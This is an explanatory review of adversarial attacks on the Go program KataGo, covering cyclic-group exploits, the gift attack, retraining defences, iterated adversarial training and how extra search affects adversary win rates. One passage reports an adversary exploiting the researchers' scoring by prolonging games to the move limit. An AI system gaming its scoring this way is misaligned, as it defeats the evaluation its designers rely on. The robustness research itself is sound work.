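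A convolutional network and a hybrid network were each given 24 games published by Wang and colleagues, all containing cyclic groups. Each network predicted who would own the stones at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. A network that always answered 0, meaning it had no idea, would have an error of 1. The convolutional network did much worse than that, and the hybrid did about the same on average.

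A fully confident wrong answer on this scale has a squared error of 4, so if every answer had been fully confident, the convolutional network would have been wrong about 65% of the time and the hybrid about 27%.

Ju and colleagues also had both networks play the original cyclic adversary from positions in these games where a loop was already on the board. They played 30 games from each of the 24 positions, 720 in all. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of its games and the hybrid 23.9%, close to the error rates one would guess from their ownership predictions.

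Transformer blocks also helped with ladders, which can run across the whole board. Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict whether the threatened stones would escape. This output was 59% accurate with the convolutional network and 80% accurate with the hybrid. The hybrid seems better at combining distant information in general, which may be why it did better on loops.

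The result doesn't show that the hybrid is safe from a determined opponent, because the adversary was trained against KataGo and not fine-tuned against either of these networks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked fairly safe before an adversary was trained against it, when it lost only 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. That figure isn't directly comparable with the hybrid's 23.9%, because in their games the adversary started from an empty board and had to build the loop first.

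### Data, depth and deep learning

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because it may give a program little reason to explore unusual strategies and let it settle on a way of judging groups that fails on loops. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned only from human games and also misjudged loops, which is evidence that self-play isn't necessary for the error. Human games rarely contain large loops either, so both results fit the idea that the networks have seen too few examples.

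The comparison isn't decisive because Ju and colleagues' networks were small and far weaker than the 2022 KataGo, and may have misjudged those positions for other reasons. Testing the networks on pairs of positions, one with a closed loop and one with a broken loop, would show whether the loop itself caused the errors.

KataGo's own training provides better evidence for the role of data. In December 2022, its developers began using positions with cyclic groups as the starting point for a small share of self-play games, and Wu reported that many of the network's evaluations changed dramatically within two months. Networks of the same design could therefore judge at least some cyclic groups better once they had been trained on examples.

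A shortage of examples can explain why training didn't correct the error, but not why the error goes in one direction. A network with little experience of loops might be unsure about them, or overrate some and underrate others, but KataGo treats dead loops as safe. Wu's double-counting theory predicts an error in this direction, which counts in its favour, though other learned rules could produce the same error.

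Network depth could also matter, since a network with few layers may be unable to follow a long group all the way around. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that 16 layers might not be enough for their transformer. But a group should be easier to follow on a small board, and the transformer was still highly vulnerable at 13 by 13. The 40-block convolutional network from 2022 was vulnerable on boards as small as 12 by 12. Tseng and colleagues therefore doubt that a few more layers would help, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. KataGo has since added support for transformers, which should make a larger one easier to test.

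Tseng and colleagues also consider whether deep learning in general is prone to this kind of failure. Experiments so far can't distinguish this explanation from a shortage of examples, because every program tested is a neural network trained on games with few large loops. A conventional program can count a loop's liberties correctly in a few lines of code, and training a network with this full count as an input would test Wu's theory directly. If the network still rated dead loops as safe, miscounted liberties could not be the whole explanation.

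## Experiments that retrained KataGo against the attack

If KataGo misjudges large loops because its training games contained so few of them, training it on more should help. KataGo's developers began doing this in December 2022, and Tseng and colleagues later tried a more intensive version. Both stopped the original cyclic adversary. But researchers then trained new adversaries against the retrained networks, and most of these new adversaries won by capturing loops again.

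### Self-play from cyclic positions

David Wu used the original adversary's strategy to write a set of positions by hand, each with a cyclic group already on the board. From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from these positions and then played both sides as usual. If one side captured the other's cyclic group, the value head trained on a game that the group's owner had lost.

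KataGo's developers had used this method before. Tseng and colleagues report that about 14% of KataGo's self-play games started from custom positions, including the Flying Dagger opening. As Go players found other loops that KataGo misjudged, the developers added those too, which raised the share of cyclic games to a few tenths of a percent. In February 2023, Wu wrote in the discussion of the LessWrong post first published as *Go has been un-solved* that the network's predictions for cyclic positions were still improving with each new version.

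KataGo played about 18 million training games between December 2022 and December 2023, according to a rough calculation from its published totals. Between 14,000 and 50,000 of them would have started from a cyclic position, depending on how quickly the share of such games rose.

Retraining worked against the original adversary, but the adversary's win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million training steps. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the adversary won 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) against KataGo's May 2023 network without search. It had won every game against the 2022 network, also without search. With a modest amount of search, the retrained networks stopped losing to it.

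### New attacks on the official networks

The original adversary had trained against the 2022 network, so its failure didn't show how the retrained networks would fare against an opponent trained to beat them. Wang and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attack, fine-tuning the adversary against the May 2023 network for about 1,155 more V100 GPU-days. The fine-tuned adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

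Tseng and colleagues continued training that adversary for several months, repeatedly switching the victim to KataGo's latest network, so they called the result the continuous adversary. After another 1,098 GPU-days, it won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. That network had done 3.3 times as much training on data that included cyclic positions as the May network had.

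The continuous adversary built nearly the same pattern of stones inside the loop in every game, while the original adversary varied the pattern. Tseng and colleagues suspect that retraining had removed many of the ways to attack a loop, so the adversary specialised in one that still worked.

The researchers told Wu about the attack, and in February 2024 he added positions from it to KataGo's training. This defence took effect faster than the previous one. The continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% when it played the May 2024 network.

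Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained against the May 2023 network, this time against the May 2024 network. They named the result the big adversary because it built larger, oblong loops. It won 75% of games against that network at 4,096 visits after only 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning, about 0.7% of the estimated 41,511 GPU-days used to train the victim. Its win rate was still rising, but they stopped because training against a victim with more search had come to require too much compute.

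The three win rates, 47%, 65% and 75%, came from attackers that trained differently, so they don't show that KataGo became easier to beat. When the December 2023 network searched heavily, the big adversary also did better against it than the continuous adversary did. Tseng and colleagues think the continuous adversary had settled on a narrow strategy that was hard to improve.

### The gift attack

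Training for all the adversaries above started from one that already attacked loops. To look for a different kind of attack, Tseng and colleagues started another from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. They trained it against the December 2023 network for about 1,700 GPU-days. The new adversary won 91% of games without capturing a loop when the network used 512 visits, a setting at which it is superhuman.

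The attack uses a pattern called sending two, returning one. Suppose White, the victim, has a single stone beside an empty point in an area where Black has a dead group. The attack then takes four moves:

1. White plays on the empty point, which makes a pair of stones with one liberty.
2. Black fills that liberty and captures the pair.
3. White would like to capture the black stone that took them. But that would leave exactly the stones that were on the board before step 1, and the rules forbid it, so White has to play elsewhere.
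4. Black uses the next turn to complete a second eye, and the dead group is alive.

Positional superko blocks White's recapture because it bans any repetition of an earlier board. Situational superko bans a repetition only if the same player is to move. It would allow the recapture, because it was White's turn before the gift and would be Black's turn after the recapture. White gains nothing from the gift under either rule.

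*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, follows one game at 512 visits. KataGo played White and put its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At moves 117 and 127, the adversary pushed stones into White's territory, where KataGo would eventually have captured them with correct play. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206. The offer did no harm yet, and KataGo repeated it several times over the following moves.

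At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so any further gift there would let it make a second eye. KataGo made the gift at move 344. The adversary captured both stones at move 345 and secured its second eye at move 347. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

Wu examined the network's outputs in these positions and discussed the failure in *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its experiments. He describes it as a blind spot of two or three moves that affects both the policy head and the value head. Changing the superko rule didn't change the network's predictions in these positions, although the rule decides who wins in them. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises because the version of superko almost never matters and similar shapes are common in real games, where a different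 order of moves makes them harmless.

KataGo's input marks moves that superko forbids, but the recapture becomes illegal only after Black has taken the two stones. The mark therefore appears too late to help White avoid giving them up.

As with loops, a rule that works in nearly all training games fails in a rare case. Search corrects this error much more easily, because the harm from the gift appears almost immediately, while a loop can be lost many moves before it is captured. Retraining also fixed the error. After Wu added positions from the attack to the training data, the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

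The gift adversary also did poorly against KataGo networks from before December 2023. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so he thinks it more likely that the adversary had learned to set up the position against one particular network than that the weakness was new.

During training, the adversary also learned to exploit the researchers' scoring. It used long ko fights to prolong games to the 900-move limit, when the program scored the board as it stood, even if further play would have changed the winner. At one stage, 59% of its games ended this way. Tseng and colleagues first counted these games as losses for the adversary, which cut the share to 22%, and then penalized them more than the heaviest possible defeat, which cut it to zero.

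### Human wins against the retrained network

Kellin Pelrine, the amateur who had beaten KataGo in 2023, studied the new adversaries' games and tried three of their attacks on the December 2023 network. He again played without help from a program.

He reproduced the gift attack only against KataGo without search. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the gift. Tseng and colleagues think the attacker has to balance the value of moves elsewhere on the board. KataGo plays those moves if they are valuable, but if none are, it searches the local area more and finds the consequences of the gift. A program that can query KataGo's network can apparently manage this balance better than a person can.

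He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the continuous attack against KataGo at 512 visits. In the game he won, his move 277 threatened to cut off a tail of KataGo's stones and filled one of the loop's liberties. KataGo would have lost the whole loop if it had saved the tail, so it gave up the tail. It then had one last chance to save the loop by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere. KataGo also got the critical move wrong at 4,096 visits.

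The big attack was much easier. Pelrine won on his third attempt, against KataGo at 4,096 visits. He planned to make the loop large and give his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that KataGo would have to detect the danger early. At move 142 KataGo made an eye for the loop, an odd move, since it could still have escaped in many places. Its last chance to save the loop was at move 232, when attacking one of Pelrine's groups would have produced a seki. KataGo did not make that attack, and Pelrine captured the loop at move 253.

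These are single wins by one expert, so they don't give a success rate. But they show that a human could still exploit the weakness after KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for a year, even when it used 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method depends on someone finding and entering the right positions. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate this with iterated adversarial training. They started with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round they trained the victim to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved victim.

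KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. In the games against the adversary, it learned only from its own moves, so self-play supplied about 90% of its training data. In earlier trials, the network often became much weaker at ordinary Go when self-play supplied 80% of the data or less, and it learned the defence more slowly when the share was 95% or more.

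The researchers stopped training the victim when its win rate levelled off. They stopped training the adversary when it won most games against a victim using a chosen amount of search, or when it had used up its compute budget. In later rounds, the adversary usually used up its budget first.

| Round | Victim's training (V100 GPU-days) | Adversary's training (V100 GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
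| 2 | 16 | 439 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 |

Attack took 18 times as much computation as defence, partly because of how the researchers ran the experiment. They think a better starting point in round 4, for example, could have saved 420 of the adversary's GPU-days. Even with that saving, attack would have taken over 16 times as much computation as defence.

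Tseng and colleagues then played every adversary against every victim. With at least 16 visits, each victim usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. At 256 visits, it typically won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary, but rarely all. Most adversaries also beat the victim they had trained against and all the earlier victims.

The victims retained their defenses against old attacks because games from all earlier rounds stayed in their training data. The adversaries' old games had dropped out of their training data by the next round, so their new strategies must have worked on older victims without further training against them.

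The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against their own victims once those victims used 16 visits or more. However, the ninth adversary beat all the victims, including those three, even when they searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the weaker adversaries did badly because they had got stuck on poor strategies during training, not because the defence was succeeding.

Every adversary attacked a loop, but the group inside changed from round to round. The first adversary built a small living group, and the second a very large one. In rounds 4 to 6 the adversary claimed territory and let the victim cut off part of it. In rounds 7 and 8 the inner group contained kos, and in round 9 it was a small diamond. A person who knew how to beat one version of the attack would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but the victim had to learn a new defence each time.

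### Attacks on the final network

The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits. It had trained alongside that victim's predecessors, which an outside attacker might not be able to do. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries using only the final victim.

The first, the atari adversary, started from the same early, non-cyclic version as the gift adversary but still learned to attack a loop. It won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its whole training took 1,401 GPU-days, about 5% of the victim's. It is named after the Go term for a threat to capture on the next move, because it leaves many of its own stones open to capture.

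This adversary gets the victim to build a loop held together by bamboo joints, a normally reliable shape. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between the pairs. If the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the defender connects at the other. Late in the game, the adversary surrounds the loop and threatens to split one of the joints. The victim connects, but this fills one of the loop's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole loop. The victim could have saved the loop by capturing one of the stones the adversary had left exposed.

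The original adversary's early, non-cyclic method also relied on a mistaken connection. The atari adversary was developed from a version from that period, which probably shaped what it learned.

The other new attacker, the stall adversary, began training from the finished original adversary and won 91% of games at 512 visits after 211 more GPU-days. It begins each game by passing several times. When it does this as Black, the victim could pass too and win through komi, but one of KataGo's settings prevents that. With the setting changed, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues expect that an adversary trained under the changed setting would have found another cyclic attack.

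Neither new adversary won often when the victim searched more. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, reports that the atari adversary won 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and the stall adversary won 5%. The final victim was therefore harder to attack than the 2022 network at that setting. But the ninth adversary's 59% win rate shows that there were effective attacks the two new adversaries had failed to find.

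An adversary's progress in training is also a poor guide to what more training would achieve. The original adversary improved suddenly after a long stall. The atari adversary's win rate had levelled off when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it, but they couldn't tell whether more training would produce a similar jump.

### The cost in ordinary strength

The final victim was somewhat weaker at ordinary Go than the 2022 network it started from, which won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits. The final victim was still far stronger than any human.

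The loss of strength doesn't prove that defending against the attack has to weaken KataGo. To keep their code simple, Tseng and colleagues turned off several features of KataGo's self-play, including handicap games and random changes of komi, which may also have contributed to the loss. KataGo's official networks kept getting stronger while training on a much smaller share of cyclic games. Ju and colleagues' hybrid network did better on cyclic positions than its convolutional counterpart and was also stronger in ordinary full-size Go, with a win rate of 60.9% compared with 53.6%.

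### What it means for a network to be defended

The May 2024 network held up against the two attacks that Wu had just added to its training, losing 3% of games to the continuous adversary and none to the gift adversary. But it lost 75% to the big adversary, which could adapt to the new network. Tests against the first two alone would have made the network look well defended, because a fixed attack shows only whether the victim still loses to one opponent's way of playing.

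Tseng and colleagues propose measuring a defence by the cost of breaking it. In simplified notation, the training-compute robustness of a player $\pi$ at level $p$ is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min\{\,C(\pi_{\mathrm{adv}}) : \pi_{\mathrm{adv}} \text{ wins at least } 1-p \text{ of its games against } \pi\,\}$$

where $C$ is the compute needed to train the adversary, which may use no more computation per move than $\pi$ does. Any successful attack gives an upper limit on this cost, since a cheaper one may exist. At $p = 0.5$ the cost can never exceed that of training the victim itself, because a copy of the victim would win half the games.

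In the table, each adaptive attack's compute, given as a share of the victim's, includes all the training the adversary inherited from earlier versions. The last column counts only the final stage of training, which is closer to what someone would need if they could start from an existing adversary.

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Win rate | Share of victim's compute | Final stage (V100 GPU-days) |
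|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | fine-tuned original | 4,096 | 47% | 13% | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% | 1,098 |
| December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% | about 1,700 |
| May 2024 | big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% | 293 |
| Final iterated | ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% | 1,005 |
| Final iterated | atari | 512 | 81% | 5% | 1,237 |
| Final iterated | stall | 512 | 91% | 9% | 211 |

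These percentages use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues used. The original adversary's training compute was 10% of its victim's under the new estimate, compared with 14% under the old estimate. The 26% for the ninth-round adversary covers all nine rounds of its training.

Tseng and colleagues also apply a second standard they call human robustness. A Go program fails it if someone of ordinary skill could take over from it at a well-chosen moment and reliably turn a loss into a win. All the retrained networks fail. Against the cyclic attacks, an amateur could usually just capture the group inside the loop, which has few liberties, and against the gift attack, the amateur would only have to keep the two stones.

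### Whether more attacks would make a better defence

Retraining stops almost any particular attack and takes little compute, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Their nine rounds of retraining could have been too few, and finding new attacks took by far the most compute.

At the average compute used in those rounds, a hundred attacks would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than all of KataGo's training up to May 2024, while learning to defend against them would take only about 3,100. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less compute. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the network's internal activations directly and so doesn't require finding real games that cause the failure.

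Wu's comments on *Beyond the Board* give a reason to doubt that a hundred would be enough. Cyclic groups differ in their size, the kind of eye they have, how solidly their stones connect, whether the group inside is alive, how many liberties each group has, and whether there are kos, among other things. Ten such features with two options each would allow 1,024 combinations. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play covers them fairly well, and what the network learns from them doesn't seem to carry over to loops. Wu expects each adversary to find one or two flaws more or less by chance, leaving many others undiscovered.

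The number of attacks a defence must train against depends on how well that training generalises to other attacks. Some of it did generalise. The final victim lost only 5% of games to the continuous adversary, which it had never played in training, and the victims had improved against that adversary over the first four rounds. But the improvement stopped after round 4, and the ninth-round adversary won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never played in training.

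Tseng and colleagues mention alternatives to collecting attacks one at a time. One is to train against a whole population of strategies. Another is to use a training method designed to approach unexploitable play, like the one DeepNash used to learn the board game Stratego. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning while it is under attack, so that the adversary no longer has a fixed target. They did not test any of these ideas on KataGo.

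### KataGo's networks since 2024

The May 2024 network seems to be the newest with a published adaptive attack. That same month, KataGo's developers introduced a larger network design that was much stronger at the same number of visits. Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because their software would have needed more work to run it.

KataGo's training site announced another two strong networks in 2026. An outside contributor trained the first, released in March, mostly on KataGo's public data with a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters). The second, released in April, is larger, and KataGo began using it for self-play. The announcements don't mention cyclic groups, but neither did those from December 2022, when the developers started training on them, so we can't tell from the announcements whether Wu has added more positions since 2024.

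The KataGo project has also released transformer networks. In *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights". The notice gives no results for cyclic positions, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was vulnerable to them.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an attack trained against any of these newer networks, or evidence that they would withstand one. Each retrained network that researchers did attack lost at least 47% of its games at 4,096 visits to an adversary trained to beat it, so the newer networks may well have the same weakness. Testing them could take fairly little computation. Fine-tuning the big adversary took 293 GPU-days, though a larger victim would take more computation to play against.

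## Experiments that varied the amount of search

Training KataGo on examples of one attack didn't protect it against the next. More search at each move might protect it more broadly, because search works with any network and needs no examples of the attack. The adversaries win less often when KataGo searches more, but the best of them still win a large share of their games at search settings far beyond what KataGo needs to be superhuman.

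### Win rates at high visits

Wang and colleagues tested the original cyclic adversary against the 2022 network at three levels of search. The adversary always used 600 visits per move. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, 41 of 50 (82%) when KataGo used a million, and 36 of 50 (72%) when KataGo used ten million.

Few people would run KataGo at ten million visits, because a single move would take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as much search in its games against top professionals.

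The 95% confidence intervals for the two smaller samples are about 69% to 91% and about 58% to 84%. They overlap so much that the drop from 82% to 72% could be due to chance, but the drop from 97.3% to either figure could not. To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran the search on many threads, 10 for a million visits and 1,024 for ten million. More threads usually make a program weaker at a fixed number of visits, so the program might have lost somewhat less often with a slower, single-threaded search.

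When KataGo lost at ten million visits, it lost by wide margins. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes records of eight games at this setting. The adversary won six, by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

Tseng and colleagues ran similar tests with up to 65,536 visits on the retrained networks and the transformer. The table lists each adversary's win rate when the victim searched less and when it searched more.

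| Victim | Adversary | Less search | More search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | original cyclic | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 82% at 1 million, 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 network | fine-tuned original | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 network | continuous | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 network | big | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Final iterated victim | ninth round | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
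| Final iterated victim | atari | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Final iterated victim | stall | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |
| 2022 network | passing | 100% with no search | 15% at 8, 0% at 32 |

The transformer, playing with 65,536 visits, lost 78% of its games to its own adversary. Its estimated rating at that setting is 3,974, only slightly above the best human rating on record, so this result is weaker evidence about clearly superhuman play than the others. The December 2023 and May 2024 networks are superhuman with 64 visits, and at 65,536 they search 1,024 times as much.

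The December 2023 network seems to have gained the most from the extra search, but part of that gain came from playing a weak opponent. The big adversary, which had trained against the May 2024 network, won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the continuous adversary won 27%. The figure for the May 2023 network comes from only 40 games, of which the adversary won seven.

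### Attacks that search defeats

The passing, atari and stall adversaries win almost no games when the victim searches more. The passing attack fails because a search that includes passing soon reaches the end of the game.

In the atari attack, the adversary captures the loop right after the victim makes a mistaken connecting move. The victim's search needs to find only that one reply to avoid the mistake, but the adversary still won 81% of games against a victim with 512 visits.

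A low prior could explain this. If the policy head gave the capture a prior of 0.001 and the value head rated all the replies equally, the search would send about one in a thousand of the visits beneath the connecting move to the capture. It would probably miss the capture with 512 visits and find it with 4,096. These numbers are invented, but they fit the drop from 81% to 4%.

When victims searched more, the stall adversary's win rate dropped about as steeply as the atari adversary's. This drop is harder to explain because the stall adversary started from the finished original adversary, which beats victims that use far more search, and Tseng and colleagues expected it to do the same.

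None of the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained against the retrained networks had faced more than 1,024 visits during training. The continuous, big and ninth-round adversaries nevertheless went on winning at 65,536, while the gift, atari and stall adversaries were effective only at low visits. Tseng and colleagues considered several reasons for the difference:

- The successful adversaries had more training. Counting what they inherited from earlier versions, they had between 3,671 and 7,337 V100 GPU-days, compared with between 1,401 and 2,434 for the others.
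- The successful adversaries started from versions that could already beat a victim with a lot of search, which may have steered them away from fragile strategies. The gift and atari adversaries started from an early version that could not.
- The continuous and ninth-round adversaries also trained against a series of intermediate victims, so the difficulty rose in smaller steps.

The stall adversary doesn't fit the second explanation. The big adversary doesn't fit the third, because it trained against only one network. The original cyclic adversary trained for only 2,223 GPU-days, which doesn't fit the first explanation unless training directly against victims with up to 131,072 visits made up for the limited compute. With so few adversaries, chance in training could also account for much of the difference.

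### Other explanations for the lower win rates

A lower win rate doesn't prove that KataGo judges loops better when it searches more. Wang and colleagues name three other possible reasons.

The adversary may predict KataGo's moves less accurately when KataGo searches more. The adversary's usual search assumes that KataGo plays straight from the policy head. With more search, KataGo plays the policy head's first choice less often, so the adversary's plans go wrong even if KataGo is no better at judging loops.

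Wang and colleagues tested whether the cyclic adversary wins less often against victims with more visits because it predicts their moves poorly. They used an older version of the adversary, trained against victims using at most 256 visits. With the usual kind of search, it won less often as the victim's visits increased. With the recursive search, which runs the victim's own search to predict its moves, it won all 90 games at every setting tested. So in this range, poor predictions caused the whole decline. The recursive search takes too much computation to repeat the test at thousands of visits.

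The victim may also differ from the ones the adversary trained against. The original adversary trained against victims with at most 131,072 visits, so it had never played one with ten million. An adversary trained against victims with that many might win more often, but the training games would take an enormous amount of computation.

A program that searches more might form fewer loops for reasons unrelated to their danger. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who rarely eats poisonous mushrooms because they hate all mushrooms, but who may be no better than anyone else at recognising the poisonous ones.

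The games at a million visits are evidence against this last explanation. Kellin Pelrine examined the nine games out of 50 that the adversary lost. In five of them, the adversary had trapped a loop and could have forced a win, but made a mistake that let the loop escape. If the adversary's 41 wins also came from trapped loops, KataGo got into a lost position this way in at least 46 of the 50 games, and searching a million positions per move hardly stopped it from forming loops or letting the adversary surround them.

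The win rate overstates how often KataGo withstood the attack in these games. KataGo won 18% of them, but in more than half of those wins, it survived only because the adversary failed to finish the attack.

### Tests on fixed positions

Wang and colleagues took positions from finished games and varied only KataGo's search, to separate KataGo's judgement from the adversary's mistakes. The adversary was not playing, so its predictions and training could not affect the results. Every position already contained the danger, so the results also did not depend on whether KataGo would have avoided forming a loop.

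Pelrine chose ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits per move, had lost to the older version of the adversary. In each game he found KataGo's last chance to win, assuming perfect play by both sides afterwards. He looked for positions where some moves clearly won and others clearly lost. Many positions don't have such a clear split, because a player can often put off the decision by making a threat that the opponent must answer.

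Wang and colleagues then ran KataGo on these positions with between 5,000 and 500,000 visits and recorded which move it ranked first. They counted a move as inconclusive if it only postponed the decision. They later repeated the test on six positions from other games, where the adversary could capture the loop just three moves after KataGo's mistake. The adversary makes one move, KataGo replies, and the adversary captures.

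| KataGo's visits | Ten positions: correct | Inconclusive | Wrong | Six short traps: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

More search clearly helped KataGo in these positions, as it found two correct moves at 5,000 visits and eight at 500,000. The zeros at 1,600 visits are uninformative, because Pelrine chose positions that KataGo had got wrong at that setting. KataGo's search is partly random, so it might have found a few of the right moves on a second attempt at 1,600 visits, and repeating the test would have shown how many. But luck of this kind would help about equally at every level of search, so it can't explain the improvement between 5,000 and 500,000 visits.

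The short traps are surprisingly hard for KataGo, given that a strong human player can read three moves ahead at a glance. KataGo needed at least 50,000 visits to find the right move in any of them. In the most difficult one, it failed with a million visits but found the right move with 2.5 million and with ten million.

A search can look three moves ahead with fewer than 50,000 visits if it visits the right moves, so low priors or wrong evaluations probably directed KataGo's visits to other moves. After finding that its preferred move loses, the search must also find a move that saves the loop, and that move may have a low prior too.

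All these positions came from games against a victim with only 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, using five positions from randomly chosen games that the adversary had won against KataGo with a million visits. Each position was again KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo was given a billion visits to choose a move, and it chose a losing move in all five positions.

Wang and colleagues say that a billion visits is roughly a hundred times what programs typically use in computer tournaments. If ten million visits take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, a single move with a billion visits would take more than four days.

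The test shows that the error can persist even with an enormous search, but not how often it does. The five positions all came from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, so they were harder than a typical position with a loop. Five failures out of five are also consistent with a success rate of up to about 50% on positions like these. And KataGo can save the loop earlier in the game, when this is usually easier, so that it doesn't have to find the saving move at its last chance.

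### How the attack adapts to search

The adversary can counter a deeper search by setting a deeper trap. Wang and colleagues measured a trap's depth in moves-to-capture, the number of moves by both players from KataGo's last chance to win until the adversary captures the loop. They assumed that the adversary captured as quickly as possible. They also counted any moves KataGo had played that delayed the capture, because its search had probably rated them as useful.

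One comparison used two random samples of 25 games that the adversary had won. In the first sample, KataGo used 1,600 visits against the older adversary. In the second, it used ten million visits against the finished adversary. One game, which had an unusually complicated triple ko, was replaced.

| | KataGo with 1,600 visits | KataGo with 10 million visits |
|---|---|---|
| Average moves-to-capture | 6.36 | 8.36 |
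| Standard deviation | 2.87 | 2.69 |
| Shortest traps | 3 moves, in six games | none under 5 moves |

The difference is one extra move by each player. If the two kinds of game had the same average, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time ($p = 0.014$). Wang and colleagues also found that positions from the games with more search were more complex, with more plausible moves to consider.

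The researchers conclude that the adversary learned to prefer deeper traps when it trained against victims that used more search. Its training history supports this, because it began setting reliable deep traps and beating victims that used heavy search at around the same time, near the end of training.

The adversary may also have set the same mixture of traps in both cases, with KataGo escaping the shallow ones when it searched more. The samples included only games the adversary won, so the remaining traps would look deeper even if the adversary hadn't changed. Wang and colleagues think this effect must be small because the adversary still won about three-quarters of its games at ten million visits.

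However, leaving out a quarter of the games could change the average considerably. Six of the 25 games with less search, or 24%, had a three-move trap. Without them, the average rises from 6.36 to 7.42, an increase of about half the observed difference. This is an extreme case, since it assumes that KataGo escaped from every three-move trap and no others, but it means that the two averages alone don't prove how much the adversary adapted. To measure that, one could play both versions of the adversary against the same victim and compare all their traps, including the failed ones.

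Each extra quiet move before a capture multiplies the visits needed to reach it, so even a small increase in depth can cancel out a large increase in search. The adversary gets this advantage without searching more, because it learned in training which shapes lead to slow captures.

### More search for the adversary

The adversary uses 600 visits per move. About half of them evaluate a position with the victim's network, and the rest use the adversary's own much smaller network, so each move takes about as much computation as 300 of the victim's visits. When KataGo uses ten million visits, it does roughly 33,000 times as much computation per move as the adversary.

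More search doesn't help the adversary. Wang and colleagues found that the cyclic adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits against the 2022 network, which used 4,096. More visits didn't help the passing adversary either when its victim used 8.

One reason may be that the adversary's search models the victim as playing without search, so more visits fit the adversary's moves more closely to that model and could make them worse against the real victim.

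Wang and colleagues also tried a small improvement to the adversary's predictions of the victim's moves. When KataGo plays without search, it averages its policy over rotated and reflected copies of the board. If the adversary does the same averaging, its predictions are exact for a victim without search, but each one takes up to eight times as much computation. The change did not improve the adversary's results against the victim with 4,096 visits.

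Simulating some of the victim's search seems more useful. Wang and colleagues revisited the five games at a million visits in which the adversary had lost a winning position. They had the adversary choose its move again using the recursive search, with different numbers of simulated visits for KataGo.

| Simulated visits for KataGo | Positions where the adversary kept its win |
|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0 of 5 |
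| 10 | 2 of 5 |
| 100 | 3 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5 |
| 10,000 | 4 of 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 5 |

Simulating 100 visits at each of the adversary's 600 visits adds about 60,000 visits per move, only 6% of the million KataGo was using. This would have rescued three games. If the adversary had gone on to win them, its win rate at a million visits would have been 88% instead of 82%.

A test with complete games supported the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues matched a slightly less trained adversary using 128 visits against a victim using 8,192. They played 48 games at each level of simulated search. The adversary tended to win more often with more simulation, although the increase was uneven. The win rates at very high visits therefore probably understate how vulnerable KataGo is, because the adversary was predicting KataGo's moves with the method that takes the least computation.

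Tseng and colleagues were concerned that the gift, atari and stall adversaries might be winning simply by searching more than their victims. The adversaries did well against victims that used 512 visits, but they used 600 themselves.

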